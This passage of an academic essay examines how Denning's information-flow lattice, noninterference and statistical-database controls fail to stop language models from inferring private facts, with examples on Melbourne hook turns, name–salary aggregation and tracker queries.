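A model can also disclose a fact that was in neither its context nor its training data. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for this unusual way of turning at a junction.

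More recent evidence suggests that even a small model can identify people from context. One did so in the *LLM-Redactor* tests, although the researchers had chosen revealing prompts.

Suppose a company stores the Reddit user's address in a confidential file, and its assistant reads only the user's public posts and writes "lives in Melbourne". Changing the address in the file would not change this output, so noninterference holds. The output's public label is correct by Denning's rules, even though the output reveals part of the address.

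The information did flow from the address to the output, but the first step happened outside the computer, when living in Melbourne led the user to write about hook turns. Denning and Denning would restrict the flow through which someone learns a secret value, which here would mean stopping the user from complaining about traffic.

Separate modules and differential privacy do not help either, because the model needs only information about where drivers make hook turns, which it would have without any data about the user.

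### Names, salaries and the aggregation problem

Denning briefly discussed sensitive combinations at the end of her 1976 paper. She wrote that a database can control names, salaries and (name, salary) pairs separately if it keeps names in one class and salaries in another. With the classes {name} and {salary}, a pair has the class {name, salary}. Someone who prints badges can receive the names, an economist can receive the salaries, and only the payroll office needs both.

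This works because the two parts have different classes. If names and salaries are both public, the join of their classes is also public.

The lattice also cannot express the common policy of letting someone see two sets of data but not their combination. The company may want to give the economist a staff list and a shuffled list of salaries without letting her know who earns what. But by Denning's fourth assumption, if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, so anyone who may receive the names and the salaries may also receive the list that pairs them.

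The company can avoid this problem by treating the link between the lists, such as a table of employee numbers, as a third object with its own class. A program that pairs names with salaries has to read the table, so its output has the class {name, salary, link}, which the economist may not receive. But a language model can guess part of the link, for example that the highest salary belongs to the managing director. Because it never read the table, its answer has the class {name, salary}.

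A collection can be more sensitive than any of its items, which database researchers call the aggregation problem. One entry in a military telephone directory may be harmless, while the whole directory shows how the organisation works. Denning and Denning's 1977 rule for database queries does not distinguish between the two. The query procedure joins the classes of all the requested records and compares the result with the user's clearance, so a request for one public entry and a request for ten thousand public entries both pass.

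Denning returned to the subject in her work on databases that release only statistics. *The Tracker* (1979), which she wrote with Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz, deals with ways of combining permitted statistics to obtain a forbidden one. For example, a hospital might release salary totals only for groups of at least five people. If it has 12 surgeons, of whom one is a woman, anyone can ask for two totals:

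| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 12 | €1,450,000 |
| Male surgeons | 11 | €1,330,000 |

Both groups are large enough, and the difference between their totals, €120,000, is the woman's salary. Differential privacy can weaken this attack by adding random noise to each total, although the ε values of successive answers add up.

### Who has to foresee the combinations

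One possible repair is to give every fact its own category, so that a label records which facts went into a result, and then list the combinations that need protection. This would work for names and salaries. But 20 facts form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all, and somebody has to decide which ones are dangerous.

The list would also have to be separate from the flow relation, because under the lattice, if two facts may each flow to the public, their combination may too. Denning required this for consistency, and that reason still applies because a reader who receives the facts separately can combine them. To enforce the list, the system would need a record of what each person has already received, and the record would still omit what they had learned elsewhere.

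Relabelling therefore moves most of the problem to whoever writes the list. They have to predict what a model can work out from facts that look harmless, and a later model may work out more from the same facts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar point about training data. Before a developer can remove confidential data, treat it differently in training or filter the results, someone has to identify it, which is a hard classification problem.

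A second model could do part of this work by reading each output y and assigning it a class C(y) based on its content, such as {location} for a text that reveals where someone lives. The output would then have the class

D₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Dₙ ⊕ W ⊕ C(y)

This checker can only raise a label, whereas FLOWSEAL's can approve a release that the flow rule would block. If this checker misses an inference, the output still has the join of its sources' classes, so it is as well protected as it would be under Denning's rule alone. However, false alarms would add to label creep, and the checker would probably miss kinds of private facts that it had not been set up to detect.
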